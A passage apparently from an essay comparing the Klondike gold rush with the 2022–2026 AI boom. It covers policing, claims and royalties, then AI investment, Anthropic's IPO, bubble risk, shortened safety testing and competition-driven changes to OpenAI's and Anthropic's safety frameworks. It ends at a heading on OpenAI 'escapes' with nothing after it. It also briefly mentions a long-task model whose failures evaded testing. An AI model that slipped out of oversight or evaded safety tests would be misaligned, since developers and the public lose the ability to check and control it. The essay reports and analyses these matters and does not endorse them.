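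The police had a quiet first year. Friesen describes them spending much of the winter cutting firewood and dealing mostly with unpaid debts. But Constantine soon clashed with the miners over who made the rules. The miners had been settling disputes at their own meetings, much as Californians had. In June 1896, two months before the find on Bonanza Creek, he sent police into one camp to overturn a meeting's decision, making it clear that a miners' vote was not the law in Canada.

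The force grew from 19 men in the Yukon at the start of 1897 to 239 by April 1898, or about one for every 125 people then on their way. A constable earned 50 cents a day, which a northern allowance doubled, while a labourer in the goldfield could earn up to ten times as much. The gap hurt morale and made it hard to keep men, but it did not cripple the force the way desertion had crippled Colonel Mason's garrison in California.

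| Measure | Date | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| New survey of claims on the richest creeks | Winter 1896–97 | Settle boundaries |
| Royalty on gold | Announced 1897, collected from 1898 | Pay for courts, police and mail |
| Customs post at Tagish | October 1897 | Collect duty on goods |
| Year's supply of food | 4 January 1898 | Prevent hunger |
| Revised claim rules and miner's licence | January 1898 | Control staking and raise money |
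| Posts on the two mountain passes | February 1898 | Hold the border and collect duty |
| Numbered boats and approved pilots | May and June 1898 | Trace missing people and prevent drownings |

### Holding the passes

Almost everyone who came by the Chilkoot or White Pass had to travel down the Tagish River, and in October 1897 the police built a post there, where a customs collector was already working. Until then Canada had collected very little duty on the route. In May 1897, about 1,400 people were climbing towards the Chilkoot summit, each with a year's goods, and they had bought 95 per cent of those goods in Seattle or Juneau, Alaska.

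In February 1898 the police moved up to the summits. Clifford Sifton, the minister responsible for the Yukon, gave the order in secret because Canada and the United States disagreed about the border. He believed that American troops were about to occupy the country as far as Lake Bennett, well beyond the passes, and that negotiating them out would take twenty years. He called it a case of "possession being ten points in the law". Sifton was also in a race for first possession. He won it, and the United States provisionally accepted the summit line in 1899.

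The police began collecting duty on the Chilkoot on 26 February, after a ten-day blizzard. American miners held angry meetings. One man called for a thousand volunteers to drive the police off the summit, but he did not want to lead them, and no attack followed.

Ottawa gave the border priority over food. Major James Walsh, the first commissioner of the Yukon, had assigned police to haul supplies towards Dawson, but a superintendent acting on Ottawa's orders cancelled that work and sent the men to the passes. Walsh restarted the hauling when he returned to Lake Bennett in March.

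### Did the food rule prevent hunger?

Dawson ran short of food in the autumn of 1897, when low water stranded the supply steamers. According to *Yukon Frontiers*, a National Park Service history of the neighbouring part of Alaska, the trading companies had worsened the shortage by stocking liquor and hardware, whose prices were rising faster than food prices. One party of police reinforcements added to the shortage when it arrived in October with too little to eat and had to draw on Dawson's stores.

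Police and traders urged anyone without supplies to leave before winter, and hundreds did. Walsh, camped beside the frozen river, bought more than 7,000 pounds of food from parties that had given up and were going home. He used it to feed people leaving Dawson on foot.

On 4 January 1898 he ordered the police to turn back anyone who did not have three pounds of food a day for a year, or about 1,100 pounds. He later reduced this to 600 pounds, when spring was near and boats could soon bring more.

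Friesen reports that nobody starved in Dawson that winter, but little of that was due to the rule. The worst of the scare was over by January, partly because so many people had left. The rule was aimed at the much larger crowd still on its way. Many of them were already carrying a year's food, as guidebooks advised, and Friesen thinks the rule's effect is impossible to measure. It probably did stop some people from hurrying to Dawson over the ice with a few weeks' rations and then living off the town. The first government supplies reached Dawson on 17 May, only two days before the police there would have run out.

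The U.S. Congress also tried to help by voting $200,000 to send a herd of reindeer to Dawson, but the moss they ate did not grow along the route. Two winters later, 125 of the 539 animals reached Circle City, Alaska.

Without the food rule, careful travellers who stopped to haul a full year's food would have fallen behind those who travelled light. Because police checked everyone at the same few places, travelling light no longer put anyone ahead.

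### Boats and rapids

Few of the people who built boats at the lakes knew how to handle them. As the boats left, the police painted a number on each and wrote down who was aboard, so that posts downriver could tell when one was missing.

The worst stretch was Miles Canyon and the White Horse Rapids. In the first days after the ice broke, the water there smashed some 150 boats and at least five people drowned. Superintendent Samuel Steele, who commanded the police on the upper river, then ordered women and children to walk around the rapids. Boats could carry people through only if a man the police judged competent was steering, and the fine for disobeying was $100. Police sometimes took the boats through themselves.

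Wrecks became much rarer after that. The order very likely saved lives, although crews that had seen the wreckage may have been more careful anyway, and those in the greatest hurry had already gone through. Under the rule, a crew that waited for a pilot was less likely to be overtaken, because the boats behind it had to wait too.

### Claims, licences and the royalty

A claim on the early Klondike creeks was 500 feet long, while the first California codes allowed plots only ten or fifteen feet square. The owner had to register the claim with a government official. In January 1898, revised rules cut new creek claims to 250 feet and reserved alternate groups of ten claims for the government. To stake ground, a person needed a free miner's certificate, which cost $10 a year. Foreigners could buy one on the same terms as Canadians, whereas California had charged foreign miners a special fee.

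Canada kept a version of the work requirement. Other people could take a claim that nobody had worked for 72 hours, unless the owner was ill, had another good reason, or had leave of absence from the gold commissioner, the official in charge of claims. A miner who needed to stop could therefore ask the commissioner for permission beforehand, instead of having to hope that his neighbours would accept his excuse afterwards, as miners did in California.

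In the rush of 1896, many miners had marked out claims longer than the legal 500 feet. Ogilvie, who had come to lay out the town of Dawson, stayed to measure the claims on Bonanza and Eldorado creeks that winter. He cut the oversized claims back to 500 feet, and the leftover strips, called fractions, became open to staking. They were valuable because the ground around them was already taken. Dick Lowe, who had carried Ogilvie's measuring chain, staked an 86-foot-wide fraction on Bonanza and reportedly took half a million dollars from it.

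The National Park Service credits Ogilvie with preventing endless lawsuits. That is plausible, because he surveyed the claims before most of the crowd arrived and had no claim of his own. California's miners were still litigating overlapping claims decades after their rush.

The royalty caused much more anger. Canada took ten per cent of each claim's gold above an exempt amount, at first $2,500 a year. American miners were used to paying nothing, and a Juneau newspaper printed a poem that called the tax robbery. Walsh told claim owners in Dawson that the money would pay for courts, police and mail. Some replied that the government had granted their leases before the royalty existed and could not add new conditions. He collected the royalty only from those who had renewed their leases since it was introduced.

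Miners also objected, with good reason, that the royalty was charged on the gold a claim produced, regardless of what it had cost to dig. Suppose a claim yielded $20,000 and the owner spent $19,000 on wages, firewood and food. He made $1,000 before the royalty, but owed ten per cent of everything above the $2,500 exemption, or $1,750, which left him with a $750 loss. The government later raised the exemption and lowered the rate, and in 1902 it replaced the royalty with a smaller tax on exported gold.

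In principle, a royalty also reduces crowding. The invented goldfield in the first section yielded $1,000,000 however many people dug there. A ten per cent royalty would leave the diggers $900,000 to share, so they would stop coming at 1,800 instead of 2,000, and the government would collect the $100,000 that crowding would otherwise have wasted. The real royalty cannot have kept many people away, because most of them expected to get rich. But it did recover some of the gold's value for the public, whereas the United States had given that value away in California.

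### Dawson, Skagway and Circle City

Crime rose as the crowd grew. Constantine reported in 1897 that people could no longer leave goods unguarded on the trails. Thieves took at least $15,000 at Tagish Lake that autumn. In their first murder case in the Yukon, police arrested Edward Henderson for shooting his partner.

Dawson may have had no murders in 1898, but historians often repeat the claim without limiting it to the town. According to the North-West Mounted Police's annual report for that year, officers brought Native prisoners to Dawson as murderers after they had killed a prospector farther south that spring. Police made about 150 arrests for serious offences in 1898, more than half of them for prostitution. That was little crime for a town of up to 18,000 people.

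Skagway, the Alaskan port below the White Pass, was far worse. By the middle of that winter, a swindler named Jefferson "Soapy" Smith controlled its criminals, who robbed travellers at gunpoint and cheated them at rigged games. The local American judge used his powers to make money, and nobody expected help from the deputy marshal. In July 1898 Smith's men robbed a miner of $2,000 in gold, and angry residents formed a vigilance committee. Smith and Frank Reid, a leader of the committee, shot each other, and both died. The gang collapsed afterward.

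Steele wrote that travellers packed away their guns at the summit and felt safe once they were in Canada. He was praising his own force, but Friesen notes that many other accounts agree. The people on either side of the summit were largely the same, a few days apart, but policing may not explain all of the difference. Skagway was a port where strangers arrived with cash and thieves could leave by the next ship. Friesen adds that people may have been calmer beyond the summit because they were relieved to have finished the climb.

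Circle City, Alaska, is a better comparison because it was a mining town on the same river as Dawson, with the same winters and many of the same miners, but no police. In September 1897 the supply steamers passed it without stopping because they could get better prices upstream. More than 180 miners held a meeting, stopped the next two boats at gunpoint and unloaded what they needed. They told Patrick Ray, an American army captain, that there was no one in authority they could appeal to.

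The miners posted guards against theft and paid Dawson prices for everything, so their meeting kept some order. But part of the food had been meant for Dawson, which was also short of food. Someone looted a company store downriver at Fort Yukon and stole $6,000. Ray had a man jailed for getting supplies under false pretences, but another miners' meeting voted to release him.

### Police or geography?

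Geography greatly helped the police. A few dozen men at the summits and on the Tagish River could check most of the people entering the Yukon. The narrow routes also made it hard for thieves to escape and for expelled troublemakers to return. No force of that size could have done this in California, which people entered by sea, over the Sierra Nevada, from Oregon and from Mexico. Some people hope that compute could be a similar control point for AI.

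The Tlingit, the Native people of the coast, had controlled the same passes for generations before this, without a modern state. They kept Russian and British traders from reaching Tlingit customers in the interior. In 1852 a Tlingit party travelled inland and wrecked a post that the Hudson's Bay Company had opened on the upper Yukon. The Tlingit held the Chilkoot until the 1880s.

But geography alone did not produce order. Nearly everyone who crossed the passes had first landed at Skagway or the neighbouring port of Dyea. These ports were as easy to watch as the summits, but the United States did not check travellers there.

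In *Maritime Certainty and International Cooperation in the Klondike and Alaska Gold Rushes*, Jones credits the peace to dependable American shipping and the common culture of many newcomers, as well as to respected Canadian policing. People who expect the next boat to bring food have less reason to fight over what is in the store. The armed seizures of autumn 1897 support this, since they came when shipping failed.

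### Allen's argument about frozen ground

In the first weeks of the Klondike rush, George Carmack told other miners where he had found gold, as local custom expected. Miners in other nineteenth-century rushes did not share their finds this way, according to the economist Douglas Allen in *Information Sharing During the Klondike Gold Rush* (2007). He argues that the harsh mining conditions and the local geography made claims very secure, so a small reward was enough to get a finder to tell others.

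Yukon mining methods help explain why. The gold lay under frozen gravel, which miners had to thaw with fires as they dug down. They piled up the gravel all winter and washed it only when the streams ran in spring. A man who sneaked onto a claim for a night could not carry off much gold, though a stranger with a pan might have done so in California. Anyone who took over a Klondike claim would have had to work it for months in view of the neighbours.

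A finder whose claim is safe loses little by telling other people, because the law does not let him keep the rest of the creek anyway. According to the National Park Service's *Teacher Resource Guide*, the discoverer on the Klondike was also entitled to two claims instead of one as a reward, and Carmack registered his before he announced the strike.

In the same account, however, Skookum Jim stayed behind to guard the ground while the others went to register it, so he did not think the claim was entirely safe. Carmack told others about the find but not Robert Henderson. *Yukon Frontiers* describes a general loss of trust as the crowd arrived, with miners locking their doors and some people jumping claims.

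That decline suggests that frozen ground alone was not enough once thousands of strangers had come, though it does not refute Allen, because it came later than the events he is explaining. A strong gang could have seized a whole claim and worked it through the winter, and the register and the police made that much harder. Allen's theory is most convincing for the autumn of 1896, when a few hundred miners knew one another. But even then there were police at Forty Mile and a legal limit on the size of claims, so we cannot tell from the Klondike what effect frozen ground would have had without them.

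A miner with a secure claim had less reason to rush, but people still hurried to stake claims.

### Favouritism, bribery and concessions

The officials who kept order also had a great deal of power and little supervision. Every commissioned police officer in the Yukon could sit as a magistrate. Inspector Belcher policed Dawson, took his turn judging the people his men arrested, and inspected the saloons' licences. Some police received a percentage of the customs and timber duties they collected. Officers were willing to enforce rules that had no basis in law if they thought it necessary.

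The claims office was the worst problem. Its few clerks could not keep up with thousands of applications, and miners had trouble finding out which ground was open unless a clerk told them. Miners accused the clerks of selling that information and places near the front of the queue. Flora Shaw, the colonial editor of *The Times* of London, visited Dawson in the summer of 1898 and reported widespread corruption. At first the government allowed its own officials to stake claims.

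Ottawa appointed Ogilvie to investigate. By then he was commissioner of the Yukon, so he was judging an administration he now led. His inquiry largely cleared Thomas Fawcett, the gold commissioner, who had already lost the post. The inquiry is weak evidence on whether the clerks took bribes, because a miner who testified to bribing one would have admitted his own offence.

A register also creates a new way to lose a claim. In September 1899 the *Seattle Star* reported that the Berry brothers had forgotten to renew their title to several of the richest claims on Eldorado Creek (reprinted in ExploreNorth's *Legal claim-jumping in the Klondike, 1899*, 2026). Returning miners called what followed a flagrant official injustice. The newspaper's readers were mostly American and its informants were angry, so the story is weak evidence of wrongdoing. But it shows that owners could now endanger a claim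 by missing a renewal date, even if they had never stopped digging.

Many miners were even angrier about concessions, which gave one company the right to mine a large area. In 1900 the government granted Joe Boyle about forty square miles of the Klondike valley. The next year it gave Arthur Treadgold's group rights over abandoned claims on several of the main creeks. Ministers argued that only companies with dredges and large water systems could profit from the poorer gravel, and later mining largely proved them right about the machinery. Small-scale miners objected that the concessions closed ground they could have worked at once. After years of protest and an official inquiry, Treadgold's group gave up its grant in 1904.

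### Disease in Dawson

Dawson stood on a swampy flat, and thousands of people moved there before it had proper drains. In 1898 patients with typhoid, which spreads through contaminated water and food, filled both wards of the new police hospital as soon as it was finished. Steele took command of the town that September. According to the University of Alberta's teaching materials on him, he set up sanitation services, had drainage ditches dug, and paid for them with fines from lawbreakers.

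The police checked people's food before letting them in, but nobody limited entry to the number the town could safely hold. Travellers had to supply their own food, while clean water required drains for the whole town, which officials started building too late.

Fire was another danger in Dawson, a crowded town of wood and canvas. Steele wrote at the end of 1898 that most of the town would have burned down long before without its new fire engine and volunteer brigade. The following April, a fire destroyed more than a hundred buildings there.

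### The Hän

The Hän had lived along this part of the Yukon long before the rush. Their fishing camp at Tr'ochëk, where the Klondike joins the Yukon, was one of the first places newcomers overran. Some families moved across the Klondike to what became Dawson, but the police had reserved land there for their post. In 1897 the community moved again, to Moosehide, about three miles downstream.

Police tried to stop people from selling alcohol to the Hän, and Canada, unlike California, did not pay for campaigns to kill Native people. But Canada gave miners rights to the creeks without first making a treaty with the Hän. Miners spread up almost every stream in Hän territory, cut the timber and hunted the game. The new border also divided the Hän between two governments.

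*Yukon Frontiers* overstates the damage when it concludes that the rush destroyed what remained of traditional Hän culture. Chief Isaac, who led the move to Moosehide, sent songs and dances to relatives in Alaska for safekeeping, and his people's descendants later brought them back. Their government, the Tr'ondëk Hwëch'in, signed a land claim agreement with Canada and the Yukon in 1998.

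## The AI boom since 2022: who enters, who pays and who profits

The AI boom began on 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Five days later its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT had passed a million users. A handful of companies now race to build the most capable models, and thousands of others build products with those models. The largest profits have gone to Nvidia, which designs and sells chips for training and running them.

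### What was found, and how the news spread

The discovery behind ChatGPT came in 2020, when *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Jared Kaplan and other researchers at OpenAI, showed that a language model's errors fell predictably as its makers used more data, more computing and a larger model. A developer could therefore estimate how much a model would improve with extra computing, whereas a miner had no such guide to the gold in the next hundred feet of gravel. But the laws predicted how well a model would guess the next word of a text, and nobody could work out from them what customers would pay for it.

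Unlike Sutter, who tried to keep his gold secret, OpenAI's researchers published their findings. Kaplan and several colleagues then left and founded a rival, Anthropic, in 2021. ChatGPT spread the news to the wider public, and anyone with a web browser could check it in a minute. The forty-niners had relied on reports that were more than a year old by the time they reached the goldfields.

Checking whether the business made money was much harder. Anthropic published its accounts only in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. In *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, Nolan (2026) calls the filing the first detailed look at the company's finances. So for nearly four years, investors had depended largely on leaks and what the companies chose to tell them.

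### The investors

OpenAI has raised about $180 billion in all (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses*). Most of it came from a $122 billion round in March 2026 that included Nvidia, Amazon and about two dozen other investors. In November it raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

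Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering, ahead of SpaceX's $75 billion in June. The shares sold for $83 and closed at about $97. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports that the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion, when the price reached $114.99. That implies a value of about $1.7 trillion at the closing price.

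Ordinary savers are now among the investors. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to a fifth of the shares for individuals. Many more people will own shares without choosing to, because their pension plans hold funds that buy shares in every large listed company. Unlike the gold seekers, these people may not know that they have joined a rush.

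### Researchers' pay and San Francisco

In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta disputed how common such offers were, and Altman had an interest in making a rival look desperate. But sums of that size are no longer far-fetched. According to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026), Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees held shares and options worth a combined $232 billion when the company went public, an average of about $44 million each.

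The average is misleading because early employees hold so much of the total. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites estimates that up to 2,800 employees have more than $10 million, which leaves almost half with less, and that 600 have more than $100 million. Most of this wealth is still on paper. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that staff could sell only a tenth of their shares on the first day. Like the passengers who came off the *Portland* with their gold, these employees are a poor guide to what the next person can expect, since most AI start-ups will never be worth nearly as much as Anthropic.

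Because AI researchers are scarce, they have some influence over how careful their employers are. Anthropic's filing warns that many of its staff joined for its safety mission and might leave if they decide the company is not living up to it. They now also own shares that could lose value if a cautious decision drives customers away, so their wealth could help or harm safety.

The Irish Times' *‘Nobody ate, nobody drank’* (2026) describes soaring wealth, rising rents and widening social divides in San Francisco, where a start-up called Artisan advertises on billboards with a version of its slogan "Stop Hiring Humans". Rents rise because companies can create millionaires faster than a city can add homes. If every Anthropic employee had sold the permitted tenth at the offer price, they would have received $23 billion before tax. A tenth of that would buy about 1,500 homes at $1.5 million each.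 Tenants who have nothing to do with AI pay more or move away, while their landlords gain, as Sutter did at his fort.

Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…* that Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares. Still, protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters on the day it went public.

### Who can enter

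Few companies can raise enough money to compete at the frontier, and chips are scarce even for those that can. Anthropic plans to spend $518 billion in the coming years, more than a hundred times its 2025 revenue, according to the Reuters analysis *AI’s race to transform the world before the money runs out* (Eisenhammer, 2026). OpenAI has promised more than $665 billion for chips and data centres.

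Building a product on another company's AI model is cheap. A start-up sends its users' requests to the model over the internet and pays the developer for the amount of text it processes. Two people with laptops can open for business in a week, much as a forty-niner could with a pan and a shovel. Unlike the forty-niner, who owned his pan, the start-up depends on a supplier that may also be a competitor. Start-ups that sell coding assistants built on Claude, Anthropic's model, compete with Anthropic's own product, Claude Code. Anthropic also relies on competitors, since nearly half its revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

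A race among a few companies may not waste much less than a race among thousands. In the economist Gordon Tullock's standard model of contests, rivals compete for one prize, and each rival's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If n equal rivals each spend whatever is best for themselves, together they spend (n − 1)/n of the prize. For a prize of $1 trillion, two rivals would spend $250 billion each, or $500 billion in all. Five would spend $160 billion each, or $800 billion in all. Adding thousands more would raise the total by at most $200 billion. The model overstates the waste in the real market, which has more than one prize, because OpenAI and Anthropic both have large businesses, and much of their spending produces models that people use.

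The cost of entry is also easy to exaggerate. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and reaching that threshold costs much less than the largest developers' spending plans suggest.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $140 million, which a well-funded start-up could pay. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so the run would take about 70 million chip-hours, assumed here to cost $2 each.

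That figure covers the final training run for a developer that already knows the methods. Researchers also use a lot of compute on experiments, many of which fail, to find better methods. A company also needs chips to serve its customers. A newcomer with $140 million and none of the methods would get a much worse model. But if the methods spread, entry could become far cheaper.

### Who has made money

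Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) gives Nvidia's revenue for the quarter that ended on 25 October as $115.8 billion, about 93 per cent of it from data centres. Its net income was $65.3 billion, or 56 per cent of revenue. Even the highest recent estimate of OpenAI's annual revenue is less than Nvidia's profit for that quarter.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Revenue | Profit or loss | Planned or promised spending |
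|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | August to October | $115.8 billion | Net profit of $65.3 billion | $390 billion to suppliers |
| Anthropic | January to June | $16.3 billion | Operating loss of $0.7 billion; net loss of $80.7 billion | $518 billion |
| OpenAI | January to June | $12.4 billion | A loss, which widened in the second quarter | Over $665 billion |

Anthropic's large net loss includes $72.4 billion that it did not pay to anyone. The company had borrowed money through notes that lenders could exchange for shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules required it to record the increase as a loss. Its day-to-day operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used. Anthropic also reports an adjusted profit of $1.6 billion, but that figure leaves out the large cost of paying staff in shares.

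OpenAI's position is harder to judge. Deutscher cites a report that its revenue was running at $50 billion a year by the end of September, up 77 per cent in twelve months. That would put it at about $28 billion a year in September 2025. But OpenAI took in $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $27 billion a year, which is below the September 2025 rate even though revenue had grown since the first quarter. The two figures may rest on different definitions of revenue. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* repeats unverified projections that the company will use up $45 billion of cash this year and $40 billion next year.

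Nvidia, the AI boom's equivalent of a shovel seller, has done very well, as its published accounts show. Few merchants of 1849 left such records. Nvidia's accounts may not be final, however. AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026), a weak source that appears to be a machine-written summary, mentions an accounting investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

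Nvidia also has to order goods long before it sells them, as those merchants did. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia's reported margins imply that the goods it sold in the quarter cost it about $29 billion, so at that pace the commitments would cover more than three years of sales. Nvidia expects to grow, so it may need the supplies much sooner, but a sudden fall in demand would leave it with a very large bill.

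Nvidia also takes a risk by helping to pay for some of its customers' purchases. Suppose it invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends all of it on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia reports $10 billion in sales, and because the chips cost about $2.5 billion to make, it has in effect bought $10 billion of shares for a quarter of the price. If the developer fails, Nvidia loses only $2.5 billion in cash, but it also loses a customer whose orders had made demand look stronger than it was.

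### What the customers have gained

The gains are less clear for businesses that use AI. According to Eisenhammer, JP Morgan wrote in August that broad productivity gains in the United States "remain elusive". Some companies may still have gained a good deal without noticeably changing the national figures.

Some young workers may already be worse off because of AI. Stanford researchers cited by Eisenhammer found in August that employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19 per cent lower in industries exposed to AI, such as accountancy, than in jobs that are hard for AI to do. The two groups of jobs differ in other ways, so AI may not explain the whole gap.

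### Is it a bubble?

In a bubble, buyers pay far more for an asset than it will ever earn because they expect to resell it for more. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, expects up to about $9 trillion of AI investment in the United States between 2025 and 2032. He calculates that the American AI industry would need about $3.55 trillion in annual revenue by 2032 to earn a 10 per cent return on that investment.

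OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $29 billion in the first half of 2026, a rate of $57 billion a year. Their combined revenue would have to double every year for six years to reach Van Nieuwerburgh's figure. That overstates the growth needed, because it leaves out what Google, Microsoft and others earn from AI. Anthropic has grown even faster than that, at least briefly, with revenue rising more than thirteenfold in a year. Even OpenAI's 18 per cent growth between the first and second quarters, which Wheatley thought would disappoint investors, would nearly double its revenue in a year if it continued. But continuing to double becomes much harder once revenue reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.

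The consultancy Bain doubts that existing markets can pay for the buildout, even with higher productivity, and thinks that new ones must emerge. Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, says that past technologies usually took 10 to 50 years to raise productivity. Lenders will not wait that long, and Van Nieuwerburgh warns that borrowing magnifies losses. If a company borrows $8 billion to build a $10 billion data centre, a 20 per cent fall in the building's value wipes out the owners' $2 billion.

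Optimists expect AI to move faster than earlier technologies because it may improve itself. Jasjeet Sekhon, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, called AI that teaches itself a "key part of the investment thesis". Anthropic's economists have modelled US growth in 2030 at 2 per cent without AI, 2.4 per cent if AI has a modest effect, 5.4 per cent if it has a substantial one and 15.4 per cent in an extreme case. They did not say how likely each case is. JP Morgan estimates that productivity would have to grow by 3 to 5 per cent a year for ten years to justify Nvidia's share price. The price therefore makes sense if AI has something like the substantial effect, but not if the effect is modest.

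Investors have not lost all caution. Ehsan (2026) reports in *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* that OpenAI had first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion but settled for less. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that on the day Anthropic's shares jumped, worries about AI pushed the main US stock indexes to seven-month lows.

AI companies are earning real revenue, and Anthropic's is growing extraordinarily fast, so the boom is not a mania over something worthless. But investors have already priced in large gains within a few years. If those gains take twenty years, many investors will lose their money, as railway investors did in 1873, even if AI turns out to be as useful as they hoped.

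### Why the bills make waiting expensive

Heavy commitments give a company less room to delay a release. If OpenAI's $665 billion in commitments were spread evenly over ten years, it would owe about $5.5 billion a month. Revenue of $50 billion a year is only $4.2 billion a month. A delay would postpone the growth that is supposed to cover the difference, though sales of existing models would continue, and the payments would still be due. A company with cash in hand can wait longer, and the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised could fund a considerable delay if shareholders allow.

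Care can also reduce revenue directly. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage rules. On first-half sales alone, that would be roughly $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion, and Anthropic would have earned less of it had it caught those customers sooner.

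## When AI companies hurried and when they held back, 2025–2026

Close competition and high costs give AI companies strong reasons to release models early. Yet in 2026 OpenAI paused training twice and cancelled a model it had planned to sell, and Anthropic stopped releasing new advanced models to the general public. During 2025 and 2026, testers also complained that OpenAI was rushing them, and both companies wrote safety rules that let them take fewer precautions if their competitors did.

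### Less time to test

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to look for dangerous abilities in its new models. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, and one of them told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months of testing. People familiar with the matter blamed competition for the shorter testing. OpenAI replied that it needed less time because it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

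Both sides agreed that testing had become shorter, but they disagreed about whether it had become worse. That same month, OpenAI revised its main safety rules, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework covers models that could help kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Every such model goes through automated tests before release. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, can then ask for slower "deep dives", such as trials with outside experts. OpenAI wrote that it needed tests suited to a "faster cadence" of releases, which it attributed to technical advances and not to its rivals.

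Automation can save time without a downside when testers already know what they are looking for, but it is less useful for catching surprises. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI let a limited number of staff use a model trained to work on long tasks. They ran into kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI cut off access, wrote new tests and then restored access for some users. This supports the testers' complaint, since some failures appear only after people have used a model for a while.

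Testing more often does not always mean testing more carefully. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in 2024 the company lengthened the interval between its full evaluations from three months to six. The shorter interval had forced teams to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones.

Bloomberg Businessweek reports that in mid-February 2025, days before Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior safety staff warned the chief executive, Dario Amodei, that without the right safeguards people could use the model to help make biological weapons. Anthropic was hurrying to keep up with competitors. It released the model on 24 February, having concluded that the model did not yet need the company's stricter protections. Anthropic had less than two weeks after the warning to reach that conclusion. That may have been enough time, but nobody outside the company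 can tell whether it would have taken longer if it had had no rivals.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's framework sorts dangerous models into two levels. A High model makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping someone with basic training to make a known biological weapon. A Critical model creates a new kind of danger, such as the ability to break into many well-defended computer systems without human help. OpenAI promises not to release a High model without adequate safeguards, and it requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development.

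But if a competitor releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and it sets itself three conditions:

- It must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must stay more protective than the competitor, and share information to back up that claim.

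The rule makes sense because strict safeguards on OpenAI's model will stop few attacks if a criminal can already plan one with another company's unguarded model. But suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a careless rival at 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 and still meet the third condition. So could every other company with the same rule, and the least careful developer would then have set the standard for all of them. The first condition ought to prevent most of this, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met that condition.

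Competitors also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. The three conditions do not apply at that step, but OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major releases.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it removed a commitment to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments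 "if competitors are blazing ahead".

This is the best evidence that competition changed a company's safety rules, because Anthropic gave competition as a reason and had little to gain from admitting it.

Anthropic argues that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do together. If one stops while others carry on without strong protections, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this had not yet happened, but it gave up the promise because it thought it likely.

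One objection is that a promise to stop matters most when a company has the most to lose by stopping. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered such promises from any developer worthless. But a pledge that a company would abandon under pressure gives false comfort while it lasts. The underlying disagreement is about whether a careful company does more good by staying at the front than by stopping, which the wording of the policy cannot settle.

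Anthropic's remaining promises depend on its position in the race. The first two rows of the table below apply to models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors at this level have strong protections | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
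| A competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could afford | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| The race is close and a competitor is careless | No specific promise, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause |

The first promise fits Lueck and Miceli's model of claiming races, in which a claimant with a clear advantage can safely wait. The model predicts the most haste in the situation described in the last row, where Anthropic has promised the least.

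### OpenAI's summer of escapes

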